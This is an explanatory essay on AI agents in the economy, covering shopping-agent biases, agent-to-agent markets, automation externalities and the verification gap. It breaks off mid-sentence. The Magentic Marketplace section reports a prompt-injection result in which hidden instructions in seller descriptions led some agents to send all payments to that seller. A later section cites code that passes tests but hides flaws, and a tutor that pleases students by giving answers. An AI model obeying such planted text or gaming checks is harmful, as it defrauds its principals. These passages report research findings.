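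Shahidi and colleagues define an agent as something that acts for a principal and explicitly set superintelligent AI aside, so they aren't replying to Korinek. Their account covers the refrigerator and the pension fund but leaves open whether a system could end up with no principal.

Alexander raises a similar objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. Later companies could sell to those companies, but however long the chain grows, every company in it ultimately exists because of something people want. Ownership also traces back to people, who had to put up the money for the first company.

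Alexander can think of two ways for the chain to break by accident. One is a closed loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and accepts steel as payment, while another uses mining robots to produce steel and accepts robots as payment. The two could go on trading and expanding without anyone wanting either product. National accountants would count the robots as investment, so the loop would add to GDP. He doesn't claim to know whether a real economy could form such a loop, which would have to supply everything from spare parts to electricity.

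The other accident is drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the one before it wanted, the mine could end up serving nobody. If each layer preserves 99 percent of the purpose passed to it, only about 37 percent of the original purpose is left after a hundred layers. Real supply chains have a safeguard, since a company loses money if its products are useless to its customers. But this only keeps each company useful to its immediate customers, which may also be automated.

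Both sides can be right. Derived demand explains why someone would set up an agent in the first place, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will still be able to redirect the agent decades later. Korinek shows that an economy could run without people, but not that an economy in which people own everything would turn into one. People would first have to lose control of their property, whether by giving it away, being cheated or robbed of it, or no longer paying attention to it. (Whether companies could stay profitable while most people had little to spend is the subject of the next section.)

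### When agents misread what people want

An agent can change what an economy produces even while its principal remains in charge. Nobody can spell out everything they want, so an agent has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) distinguish two results: the person gets a worse basket of goods, and prices may stop reflecting what people want.

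Suppose 1,000 people shop through agents. Half want tea, half want coffee, and the agents get 100 orders wrong. If 50 mistakes go each way, sellers still receive 500 orders for each drink, and growers have no reason to change what they plant. If all the agents lean towards coffee and all 100 mistakes are orders for coffee from people who wanted tea, sellers receive 400 orders for tea and 600 for coffee. The same number of people get the wrong drink, but the price of coffee rises and growers plant more of it.

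Hadfield and Koh expect prices to stay in line with consumers' preferences if each consumer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Millions of people who use the same company's agent would each be too small to affect prices, but their agents would quite possibly make similar mistakes that don't cancel out. A seller who can manipulate agents would also push the mistakes in one direction.

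Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which imperfect agents lead to lower prices, and consumers are better off even after the cost of the agents' mistakes. But sellers can use agents too. In laboratory experiments and in some real markets, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested whether shopping agents share particular preferences in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick one for a typical person with no stated requirements. They repeated this for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and shuffled the positions each time.

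Different models favoured different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. Some of the stapler brands never sold. If every shopper used the same model, sales could become heavily concentrated. A mix of models would reduce that concentration. If shoppers were split equally among these three, the Fitbit's share would be about 32 percent.

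People also favor bestsellers, so these shares don't show that agents concentrate sales more than people do. The agents had no way to tell one shopper from another, either. An agent that knew its principal swims every morning might well pick a different watch.

The effect of a product's position on the page is harder to justify. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the layout, prices, ratings and labels in 500 versions of each page and estimated how much each feature affected the agents' choices. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, compared with about 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when the agent received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

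When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted substantially between products. A software update by one company could therefore move revenue between sellers who had changed nothing. Sellers can also increase their sales by tailoring product descriptions to the agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite descriptions, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model.

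### Markets with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave every customer and every business an agent, so businesses could respond to customers in a way that a shop page can't. Each customer wanted Mexican food or building work, and had a list of one to three items and one or two other requirements, such as live music or free parking. The agents could search, ask questions, make offers and pay.

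Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by what it was worth to the customer minus the price. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a meal cost $10 on average, a customer who paid $8 gained $12 when the meal met every requirement and lost $8 when it didn't.

When the customers' agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to find businesses themselves, though the leading models still did better than always buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

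Total consumer gains fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.) Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. This undercuts one of the main hopes for shopping agents, that they will compare options a person has no time to look at.

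The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, which won between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Third offers rarely won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5-fold. Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm if later ones are no better. But if real agents behaved like this, a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its prices or cooking better food, and sales would tend to go to the businesses with the fastest software.

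Businesses could also cheat. Fake awards and reviews swayed some models, and instructions hidden in a business's description often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do much better. In the mock shop, the newer models tested made far fewer elementary errors, such as missing the cheapest of several identical products. But they still favored products in certain positions, and those positions differed from model to model. More capable agents may therefore make fewer mistakes without being neutral between sellers.

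### What a better agent is worth

If some agents bargain better than others, delegation also affects how buyers and sellers divide the gains from trade. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied this by having agents haggle over listings of real consumer products, but no products changed hands. In Project Deal, agents traded things that people owned and then handed over.

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them again. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total.

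Anthropic ran the market three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The participants didn't know which model represented them.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku, and its users completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

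The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance.

This was a small experiment among volunteers who work for an AI company, and Anthropic sells both models. Still, the assignment was random, and the finding on prices is plausible. If better agents cost more, that finding matters for inequality. People who could afford one would pay a little less for most things and receive a little more for what they sold, at the expense of people with weaker agents, who would have no obvious reason to switch.

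Instructions mattered much less than the model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or, once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, on the sale price. Hadfield and Koh worry about a market in which such instructions do work. Each side would then have a reason to choose a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents can miss a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner and $70 to a buyer. If the owner's agent refuses anything below $65 and the buyer's refuses to pay more than $45, there is no deal, and the owner and buyer lose the $30 they could have shared.

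Project Deal also produced an example of a misread preference. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but bought something he didn't need.

### How much agents buy today

Nobody has a good measure of how much buying AI agents do. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, point out that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and automated settlement don't yet exist. The research company Gartner publishes large figures for future purchases by machines, but these are forecasts. Announcements aren't a reliable guide either. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, but the company has since withdrawn it.

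x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services as it uses them, has handled many transactions but little money. Press reports put its total at about 165 million transactions by April 2026, worth about $50 million, or an average of 30 cents each. American households spend that much in about 70 seconds at their current rate of $22.3 trillion a year.

The two numbers give opposite impressions because software can split its spending into tiny payments. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 paid look-ups at one cent each to compare washing machines, then buys one for $990. The look-ups are 99.9 percent of the payments but 1 percent of the money, and all the spending is for one family. The number of payments therefore exaggerates how much agents buy. But the $10 of look-ups also determined where the $990 went, so the value of payments can understate how much agents influence.

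Neither number shows on whose behalf the payments were made. A payment could come from a shopper's agent, a firm's purchasing software or a programmer testing the system. Both totals also rise when someone sends money back and forth between their own accounts.

Companies spend far more on equipment for machines than agents have spent through x402. In 2018 alone, they spent $20 billion on server farms, 400 times the x402 total. Those purchases fit the part of the second premise about buying for machines, but human managers approved them and the companies' owners expected to profit.

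## Whether firms can prosper when people have little to spend

A common objection to the argument about concentrated power is that automation has to stop by itself, because firms need customers. A company that replaces its staff saves their wages, but the staff spent those wages, and if every company does the same, nobody will be left to sell to. Some people conclude that firms will hold back in their own interest, while others think they will carry on until the economy collapses. Both groups assume that most spending must come from wages.

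### The "ghost GDP" scenario and the reply

The best-known story of such a collapse is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and the firm calls it a scenario rather than a prediction.

In the story, companies lay off office workers, spend part of the savings on AI, and can then lay off more. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and as more people like her start driving, other drivers' pay falls. People who still have their jobs save more in case they are next. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. GDP keeps growing for a while, but commentators in the story call this output "ghost GDP" because households see so little of the money. By June 2028 unemployment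 is at 10.2 percent, US share prices are 38 percent below their peak, and lenders have begun to doubt that people with excellent credit records can repay their mortgages.

Two days later the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). It makes these objections:

- **Accounting.** If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must rise too, so output can't boom while total demand collapses.
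- **Owners' spending.** Owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do, but companies and their owners can also reinvest profits, and governments can tax them.
- **The cost of compute.** Rapid automation would increase demand for compute and drive up its price. Once compute costs more than a worker for a given task, firms stop replacing people.

Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of workers, no response from governments, few opportunities to invest, and no limits on the growth of compute, all at the same time.

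Both firms take part in the markets they write about. CitriniResearch addresses its readers as fellow investors who should review their portfolios, and Citadel Securities wrote for institutional clients. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that CitriniResearch's memo frightened stock market investors. Neither firm offers a model that others could test, so checking their reasoning makes more sense than weighing their authority.

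The accounting objection undermines the phrase "ghost GDP" but not the whole scenario. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so output and spending match even as a slump begins. Firms with full warehouses then cut production, and measured output falls too. The scenario follows roughly this sequence, with GDP growing while companies put their record profits into compute, then shrinking for two quarters in a row by the middle of 2027.

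CitriniResearch also describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen by $15 million, and the example is meant to show how spending on AI can grow while the economy shrinks. But half of the $30 million that the employees lost goes to the AI supplier, and the other half becomes profit, or a saving for customers if the company lowers its prices. Whether the economy shrinks depends on what those people and firms do with the money.

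### Following the money

Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it, while owners earn 40, spend 10 and invest 30. Then machines replace much of the work, so wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 80. Firms can still sell everything they make, but only if owners spend or invest all 80.

| | Wages | Profits | Workers' spending | Owners' spending | Investment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
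| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Owners invest the extra profit | 20 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Owners consume the extra profit | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Owners change nothing | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

In the second and third rows, output doesn't fall, but firms make different things. Sales to workers drop by two-thirds, which ruins many supermarkets and clothing chains. If owners spend the extra profit on themselves, production shifts towards what rich people want, such as large houses and private jets. If they invest it, production shifts towards data centres, power plants and robots. A supermarket can't easily start making servers, but its shareholders can sell their shares and buy shares in a chip maker. Firms as a whole can therefore prosper without ordinary customers as long as somebody else buys what they make, although many individual firms can't.

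Investing 70 out of 100 can make sense even when workers have little to spend, as long as investors expect to profit. A new factory needs buyers for its products, but owners could buy them later, or the factory could make equipment for other factories, much like the closed loop of steel and mining robots in Alexander's story. Relying so heavily on investment makes the economy more fragile, because firms can postpone a new data centre more easily than people can postpone buying food. If investment fell by a tenth, the economy would lose 7 units of demand, compared with 3 if it had been investing only 30.

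The last row shows the recession. Suppose owners keep spending 10 and investing 30 however much they earn. At first firms produce 100 but sell only 60, so they cut production. That lowers the wage bill, and sales fall again. If wages stay at a fifth of output, the decline ends at an output of 50, where workers earn 10 and owners earn 40. Owners as a group then earn the same as at the start, even though their firms have cut the wage bill by five-sixths. Their total profit can't rise because a firm's profit is money that someone else has spent, and owners are spending no more than before.

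The example holds output at 100, although the main reason to automate is to produce more. If output tripled to 300 and workers still received a fifth, they would earn 60, and the shops that serve them would sell as much as before. Owners would receive the other 240 and would have to find a use for it. Restrepo describes a similar long run, in which total wages don't fall but labour's share does.

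In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Lichtenberg reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky cited it in support of the scenario. It supports the fear that workers may gain little from new machines for decades, but it counts against the prediction of a collapse, because British firms still found buyers for their output.

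### What central banks and governments could do

If owners hoard their profits, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes saving less attractive and borrowing to invest cheaper. In the example, the bank would have to get owners to invest or spend 40 more. CitriniResearch objects that no interest rate changes the fact that an AI agent can do a $180,000 manager's job for $200 a month. This is true, but even if the manager never got her job back, a rate cut could raise investment enough to restore output to 100, as in the second row, while workers still had only 20. Cheap credit may also help firms buy the machines that replace people.

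A government can move the money directly by taxing owners 40 and paying it to workers. Workers then have 60 to spend again, owners can still spend 10 and invest 30, and output stays at 100. The government could borrow the 40 instead, but that would mean a deficit of 40 percent of GDP every year. By CitriniResearch's figure, the US government ran deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic, and people knew those were temporary.

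The US government relies heavily on taxes on pay, so its revenue shrinks just as more people need help. In the scenario, federal receipts are 12 percent below forecast by early 2028, and Congress is arguing over a tax on compute. Citadel Securities expects democracies to act before things get that bad. A slump caused by hoarded profits can in principle be ended, but ending it by restoring people's income requires a government willing to tax owners.

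The US Federal Reserve is currently worried about too much spending rather than too little. On 28 October 2026 it left its interest rate at 3.75 to 4.00 percent and described inflation as elevated, and economists expected it to raise the rate in December, according to Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Firms might keep automating until they reach the last row of the table, even if every one of them can see it coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) attributes this to an externality, a cost that the decision-maker ignores because it falls on others. A firm that lays off a worker keeps the whole saving, but other firms bear most of the lost sales.

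Their model has N identical firms that sell the same product. People do every task at first, and each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Three numbers determine its choice:

- **s, the cost saving.** This is the wage minus the cost of having AI do the task. With a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.30, s is 0.70.
- **l, the demand loss.** This is what the whole sector loses in sales when one worker loses a job. If workers spend half their income on the sector's product and recover 30 percent of lost wages through new jobs or benefits, l is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35.
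- **k, the friction.** Each further task is harder to automate. When a firm has automated a fraction a of its tasks, the next one costs an extra k × a. Here k is 1.

All firms charge the same price and share total sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only l/N in sales. Its gain from that task is:

s − l/N − k × a

The firm continues until the gain reaches zero, which gives the equilibrium rate:

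a = (s − l/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole demand loss, and total profit would be highest at:

a = (s − l)/k

The difference, l × (1 − 1/N)/k, is the excess. It grows with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. The next table uses the numbers above and shows profit and workers' income per original job. Profit is the change compared with no automation, and workers' income starts at 1.

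| Firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +0.046 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 65% | +0.016 | 0.55 |
| Very many | Close to 70% | Close to 0 | 0.51 |

When there are very many firms, automation costs workers almost half their income and earns owners almost nothing. The firms automate twice as much as would be best for their own profits.

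Talking to one another wouldn't help the firms, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Suppose there are two firms and no friction, and automating a task saves a firm 0.3 but reduces demand by 0.5, split equally between them. A firm that automates alone saves 0.3 and loses 0.25 in sales, so it gains 0.05 per task while its rival loses 0.25. If both automate, each loses 0.20. Each firm is still better off automating whatever the other does, so both automate and both lose, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

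The model's result for a single firm weakens the case against concentrated sales. A monopolist bears the entire loss of demand when it automates, so it automates only 35 percent of tasks. Its workers and owners both do better than they would under competition, so breaking it up would leave everyone in the model worse off.

There are good reasons not to draw that conclusion about real monopolies. Output is fixed in the model, so a monopolist can't produce less and charge more, as monopolists are known to do. The monopolist also holds back from cutting jobs only because its own workers buy so much of what the sector sells. If a car maker with no rivals laid people off, they would cut back mainly on rent, food and holidays, and its sales would hardly fall. A firm would have to sell a large part of everything workers buy before it had much reason to spare their jobs.

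### Why only a tax on automation closes the gap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six measures by whether they remove the excess. With seven firms, the firms automate 65 percent of tasks when 35 percent would be best for them jointly, an excess of 30 percentage points. Their formulas give these results for each measure:

| Measure | Remaining excess | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 0 points | Corrects it fully |
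| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30% to 60% | 17 points | Corrects it partly |
| Workers receive all of their firm's profit | 26 points | Corrects it partly |
| Agreement among five of the seven firms | 10 points for members, 30 for the others | Fails |
| Universal basic income | 30 points | Fails |
| Tax on profits | 30 points | Fails |

The automation tax works because it charges a firm for the loss it causes to others. Each firm already bears a seventh of the 0.35 demand loss it causes, or 0.05, so a tax of 0.30 covers the rest. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such charges in 1920.

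A tax on profits doesn't change a firm's decision about whether to automate, because the most profitable option before a 20 percent tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone with no conditions, doesn't change the decision either, because it adds to every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. It could even increase excess automation if the higher profits attract new firms.

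Retraining reduces the demand loss itself. In the table's example, it would raise firms' automation rate slightly, to 67 percent, but the rate that is best for them jointly would rise from 35 to 50 percent. If laid-off workers found jobs that paid better than their old ones, the externality would reverse, and firms would automate too little.

Profit-sharing helps because workers spend some of the profit in the sector, but no firm would introduce it voluntarily, because with seven firms, a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales. Agreements between firms to limit automation have a similar weakness, since a member gains by automating more than it promised and the others can't easily see how much work its machines do.

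An automation tax has practical problems too. Tax authorities would have to measure how many tasks a firm has automated, and firms could move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and procurement records would make a rough estimate possible, and they suggest international coordination or a border charge like those in climate policy. A new company that never employed anyone is a harder case, because it has no layoffs to tax but can still take customers from firms that employ people.

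The ranking also covers only excess automation. A basic income fails on that measure but would still give people money to live on, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend adding it to the tax. The automation tax leaves workers with 76% of their original income unless the government also gives them the revenue.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The baseline model assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spent half their profits there, two firms would automate 46.7 percent of tasks instead of 52.5, and seven firms would automate 61 percent instead of 65. With very many firms the rate would still approach 70 percent, so owners' spending shrinks the excess only when there are few competitors. The baseline also assumes that the money firms pay for AI leaves the sector, although it is income for the AI supplier, its staff and its shareholders.

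This matters most when we apply the model to a whole economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the problem, since people who lose their jobs cut back on everything. But owners can also spend or invest in every sector. If they use all of their extra income, as in the second and third rows of the accounting table, total spending doesn't fall when firms automate, so firms have no lost demand to ignore. The trap therefore arises only if some income doesn't return to firms as spending, for example because owners hoard profits or spend them elsewhere. It fits industries that sell mainly to wage earners, like discount shops and cheap restaurants, better than it fits the economy as a whole.

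Falling wages weaken the trap but do not remove it. In one of the paper's examples, which has seven firms, wages drop by half a percent for every percentage point of tasks automated. Workers become cheaper compared with machines, so firms automate only 44 percent of tasks, which is still more than the joint optimum of 26 percent. Those who keep their jobs earn 22 percent less. In the extreme case, firms stop automating because people have become as cheap as machines, but such low pay still hurts workers and the shops they use.

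The model's treatment of prices is a bigger weakness. Its firms always produce the same amount and sell all of it, so a fall in demand only lowers the price. The losses to workers and owners are therefore losses of money, and the totals leave out what buyers gain from lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the problem when they discuss AI that produces more per task than a person. Such AI increases the excess in their model, because every firm tries to take sales from its rivals and none succeeds, but they add that this doesn't mean people are worse off overall. Cheaper goods may be little comfort to a laid-off worker, but as Citadel Securities argues, they could make up for much of everyone else's lost income.

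Letting new firms enter the market doesn't solve the problem either. More competitors usually mean more excess automation. In one special case, however, the prospect of an automation race keeps new firms out, and the existing firms make high profits without automating.

*When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a post on the informal blog aiwithmike, criticises the model for assuming a single sector, identical firms and owners who spend nothing. The paper itself lists these assumptions as simplifications or relaxes them. The post also criticises the model for treating the cost and abilities of AI as known and fixed. That objection has some force, because a firm unsure whether AI will work may automate slowly for reasons unrelated to demand.

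Profits could help distinguish the trap from ordinary cost-cutting. New technology that lowers costs normally raises profits, whereas the model would explain a fall in profits after whole industries laid off many workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect to see this first in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough for a test.

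### Where US growth comes from now

Both households and companies in the US have recently spent strongly. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent and business investment at 12.7 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Investment in information processing equipment, which includes servers, grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, or about 8 percent in three months, and investment in software grew at an annual rate of 9.6 percent.

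Growth rates can mislead, because AI investment starts from a much smaller base than consumer spending. Citadel Securities put AI capital spending, most of it by the largest technology companies, at $650 billion in February 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. If it grew as fast as information processing equipment, it added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. Consumer spending, at about 68 percent of GDP, added about 2.6 points. On this rough estimate, AI investment accounted for at most about a fifth of the 3.4 percent growth, and consumer spending for about three-quarters.

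Imports reduce the AI figure further. When a company installs $100 of servers containing $70 of imported chips, investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $70, and GDP rises by $30. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that a surge in imports of such goods reduced growth in the third quarter. Much of the demand AI companies create goes to foreign factories.

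Investment in machines is still far too small to replace spending by ordinary customers. American households spend about 34 times as much each year as the $650 billion invested in AI. If they cut their spending by 3 percent, AI investment would have to double to make up for it, even if none of the equipment were imported.

Machines and people may already be competing to some extent for builders and materials. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, and Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates instead, and reports that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Both explanations could be true, since heavy borrowing for data centres may itself help keep interest rates high.

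Total consumption also doesn't show who is buying. CitriniResearch says, without giving a source, that the top tenth of US earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. If so, many firms already depend on a small group of customers. But most people in that group earn their money from well-paid office work and, unlike the owners of AI companies, could lose it to automation too.

At times wages have risen more slowly than prices, and households have kept up their spending partly by saving less and drawing on their savings, according to Business Standard. They can't do this forever. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September. One weak month may mean nothing, and with petrol above $4 a gallon because of the war with Iran, people had reasons to cut back that were unrelated to AI.

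## Machines as validators: what happens when people can no longer check the work

Firms may be able to sell what they make even when most people have little to spend, but someone still has to check the quality of the goods and whether the payments are correct. AI systems already produce some kinds of work faster than people can read it. If people stop checking, the work will go unchecked unless other machines do it.

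### Four kinds of checking

Suppose a town orders a footbridge. Before it opens, people have to do four different things:

- **Check that the work is correct.** An engineer goes through the calculations to see whether the bridge will hold the weight it has to carry.
- **Check that it serves its purpose.** A councillor asks whether anyone wants to cross the river at that spot. A perfectly sound bridge can still be useless.
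- **Confirm that the payment may settle.** The bank makes sure that the right official authorised the payment and that the account holds enough money.
- **Accept liability.** The engineer signs the design, so she or her insurer pays if the bridge collapses.

Machines could take over some kinds of checking much faster than others. Banks' computers have confirmed payments for decades, and software can check a calculation. Checking whether work serves its purpose is harder. A councillor judging work done for a town, for example, has to know what the townspeople want, and they may never have written it down. A machine also can't usefully accept liability unless it owns something it can lose. Otherwise, a person or a firm has to be liable for its work.

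The word "validator" has a narrower meaning on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central bank. There, a validator confirms only that a payment may settle, by checking that the payer signed the transaction and has the coins. It does not check whether the bridge is safe. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, validators lock up coins as a deposit called a stake, and their votes count in proportion to it, so the design gives wealthier validators more control over settlement. A company with 40 percent of the stake has 40 percent of the votes, even if a thousand people share the rest. Ethereum needs two-thirds of the votes to make payments final, so that company could hold up settlement on its own, at least for a time.

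### A race between two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the economy will soon run short of reliable checking rather than intelligence. Their working paper compares two costs for every task:

Cost to automate = difficulty ÷ compute

Cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage. It has people check the result if checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety on that task.

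The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work was good. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait ten years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. A longer delay raises the cost of checking, even if the check takes only an hour, because the checker remains responsible the whole time. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often tell early how something will turn out.

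Compute can grow quickly, but people gain experience slowly. The model uses two measures to show the effect. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that are both cheap enough to automate and affordable to check.

For example, suppose the wage is 1, experience is 10 and the checking budget is 0.5. People can then afford to check any task whose outcome becomes clear within 5 months. Suppose also that these delays range evenly from 0 to 10 months at every level of difficulty, and that there is enough compute to automate the easier half of all tasks.

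| | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Gap | Automated and checked | Automated, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 25% | 25% |
| Compute doubles | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% | 50% |
| Experience then falls to 6 | 100% | 30% | 70 points | 30% | 70% |

The gap can be misleading. In the top row it is zero, even though machines do a quarter of all tasks without a check, because people could check an equal share of tasks that machines can't yet do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger lies in the last column, the tasks that firms automate but can't afford to check.

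The two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short piece of code | Runaway risk zone: a trading strategy that earns steady returns until a rare crash wipes them out |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: fixing a leaking pipe in an old house | Pure tacit zone: deciding which start-up to back |

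Catalini and colleagues point out that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they can judge the result in seconds. But firms have a reason to use AI in the runaway risk zone too, because they save on wages now and any faults appear later.

The paper often describes human time as the bottleneck, but its formula for the verifiable share contains no limit on hours. If agents write ten times as many reports of a kind that people can afford to check, the formula still counts every report as checked. A real office would start reading only a sample. Catalini and colleagues expect this too but discuss it only informally.

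### Where the checkers come from

In the table, the share of tasks that people can check falls from 50 to 30 percent because experience falls. Catalini and colleagues call the cause the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by doing it, often the routine work that firms automate first, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will later lack seniors who can spot a mistake. In the simplified version of the model, experience settles at:

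(time on routine work + time on simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

If people spend half their time on routine work and their experience fades by 5 percent a year, that experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. If machines reduce the share of time to 0.3, it settles at 6, as in the bottom row of the table. Half of the decline takes about 14 years, so firms would hardly notice it at first. The drop in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fits this account, though nobody has yet shown that it has made anyone worse at checking.

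Simulated practice could make up for the loss, but in the example it would take a fifth of people's time. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that practising with AI could compress years of experience into months. But Catalini and colleagues note that if someone can simulate a task perfectly, a machine can learn it too. Simulators may therefore work worst for the tasks where society most needs human judgement.

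The formula also leaves out what people learn from checking. An editor who reads a thousand manuscripts learns something about writing even if she never writes a book. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to train juniors by rotating them through supervised checking, which would make little sense if checking taught them nothing. Including this learning in the formula would slow the decline it predicts.

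Senior experts face a different problem, called the codifier's curse. When a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI drafted, her corrections become training data for the next model, which reduces the need for her work. She might prefer to keep her knowledge to herself, but another lawyer with similar experience can sell the same corrections, so she would only lose the fee by refusing.

Such records don't necessarily widen the gap, though. The lawyer's reasons for rejecting a clause could teach a model to write better contracts, but they could also help a junior lawyer spot bad ones. Catalini and colleagues say that records of rejected work and near misses lower the cost of checking. The gap could still grow if the cost of doing the work falls faster, and they don't settle which will.

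### Unchecked work and the hollow economy

Firms may skip checks that would benefit society more than they cost. Suppose an agent's work fails 1 percent of the time and each failure does $1,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 per job. A check that catches every failure costs $5. If the firm pays for only 30 percent of the damage, its expected loss is $3, so it saves money by skipping the check. Customers and bystanders bear the rest of the damage. This is an externality, like the lost sales in the AI layoff trap.

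Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a Trojan Horse externality, because the work looks useful when it arrives. Their examples include code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, and a tutoring program that pleases students by giving them the answers. They measure the harm as:

(1 − alignment) × share of agents' work that nobody checks × amount of agents' work

Alignment is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely agents do what people intend. It settles at a level that rises with the time people spend on oversight and falls as the gap widens:

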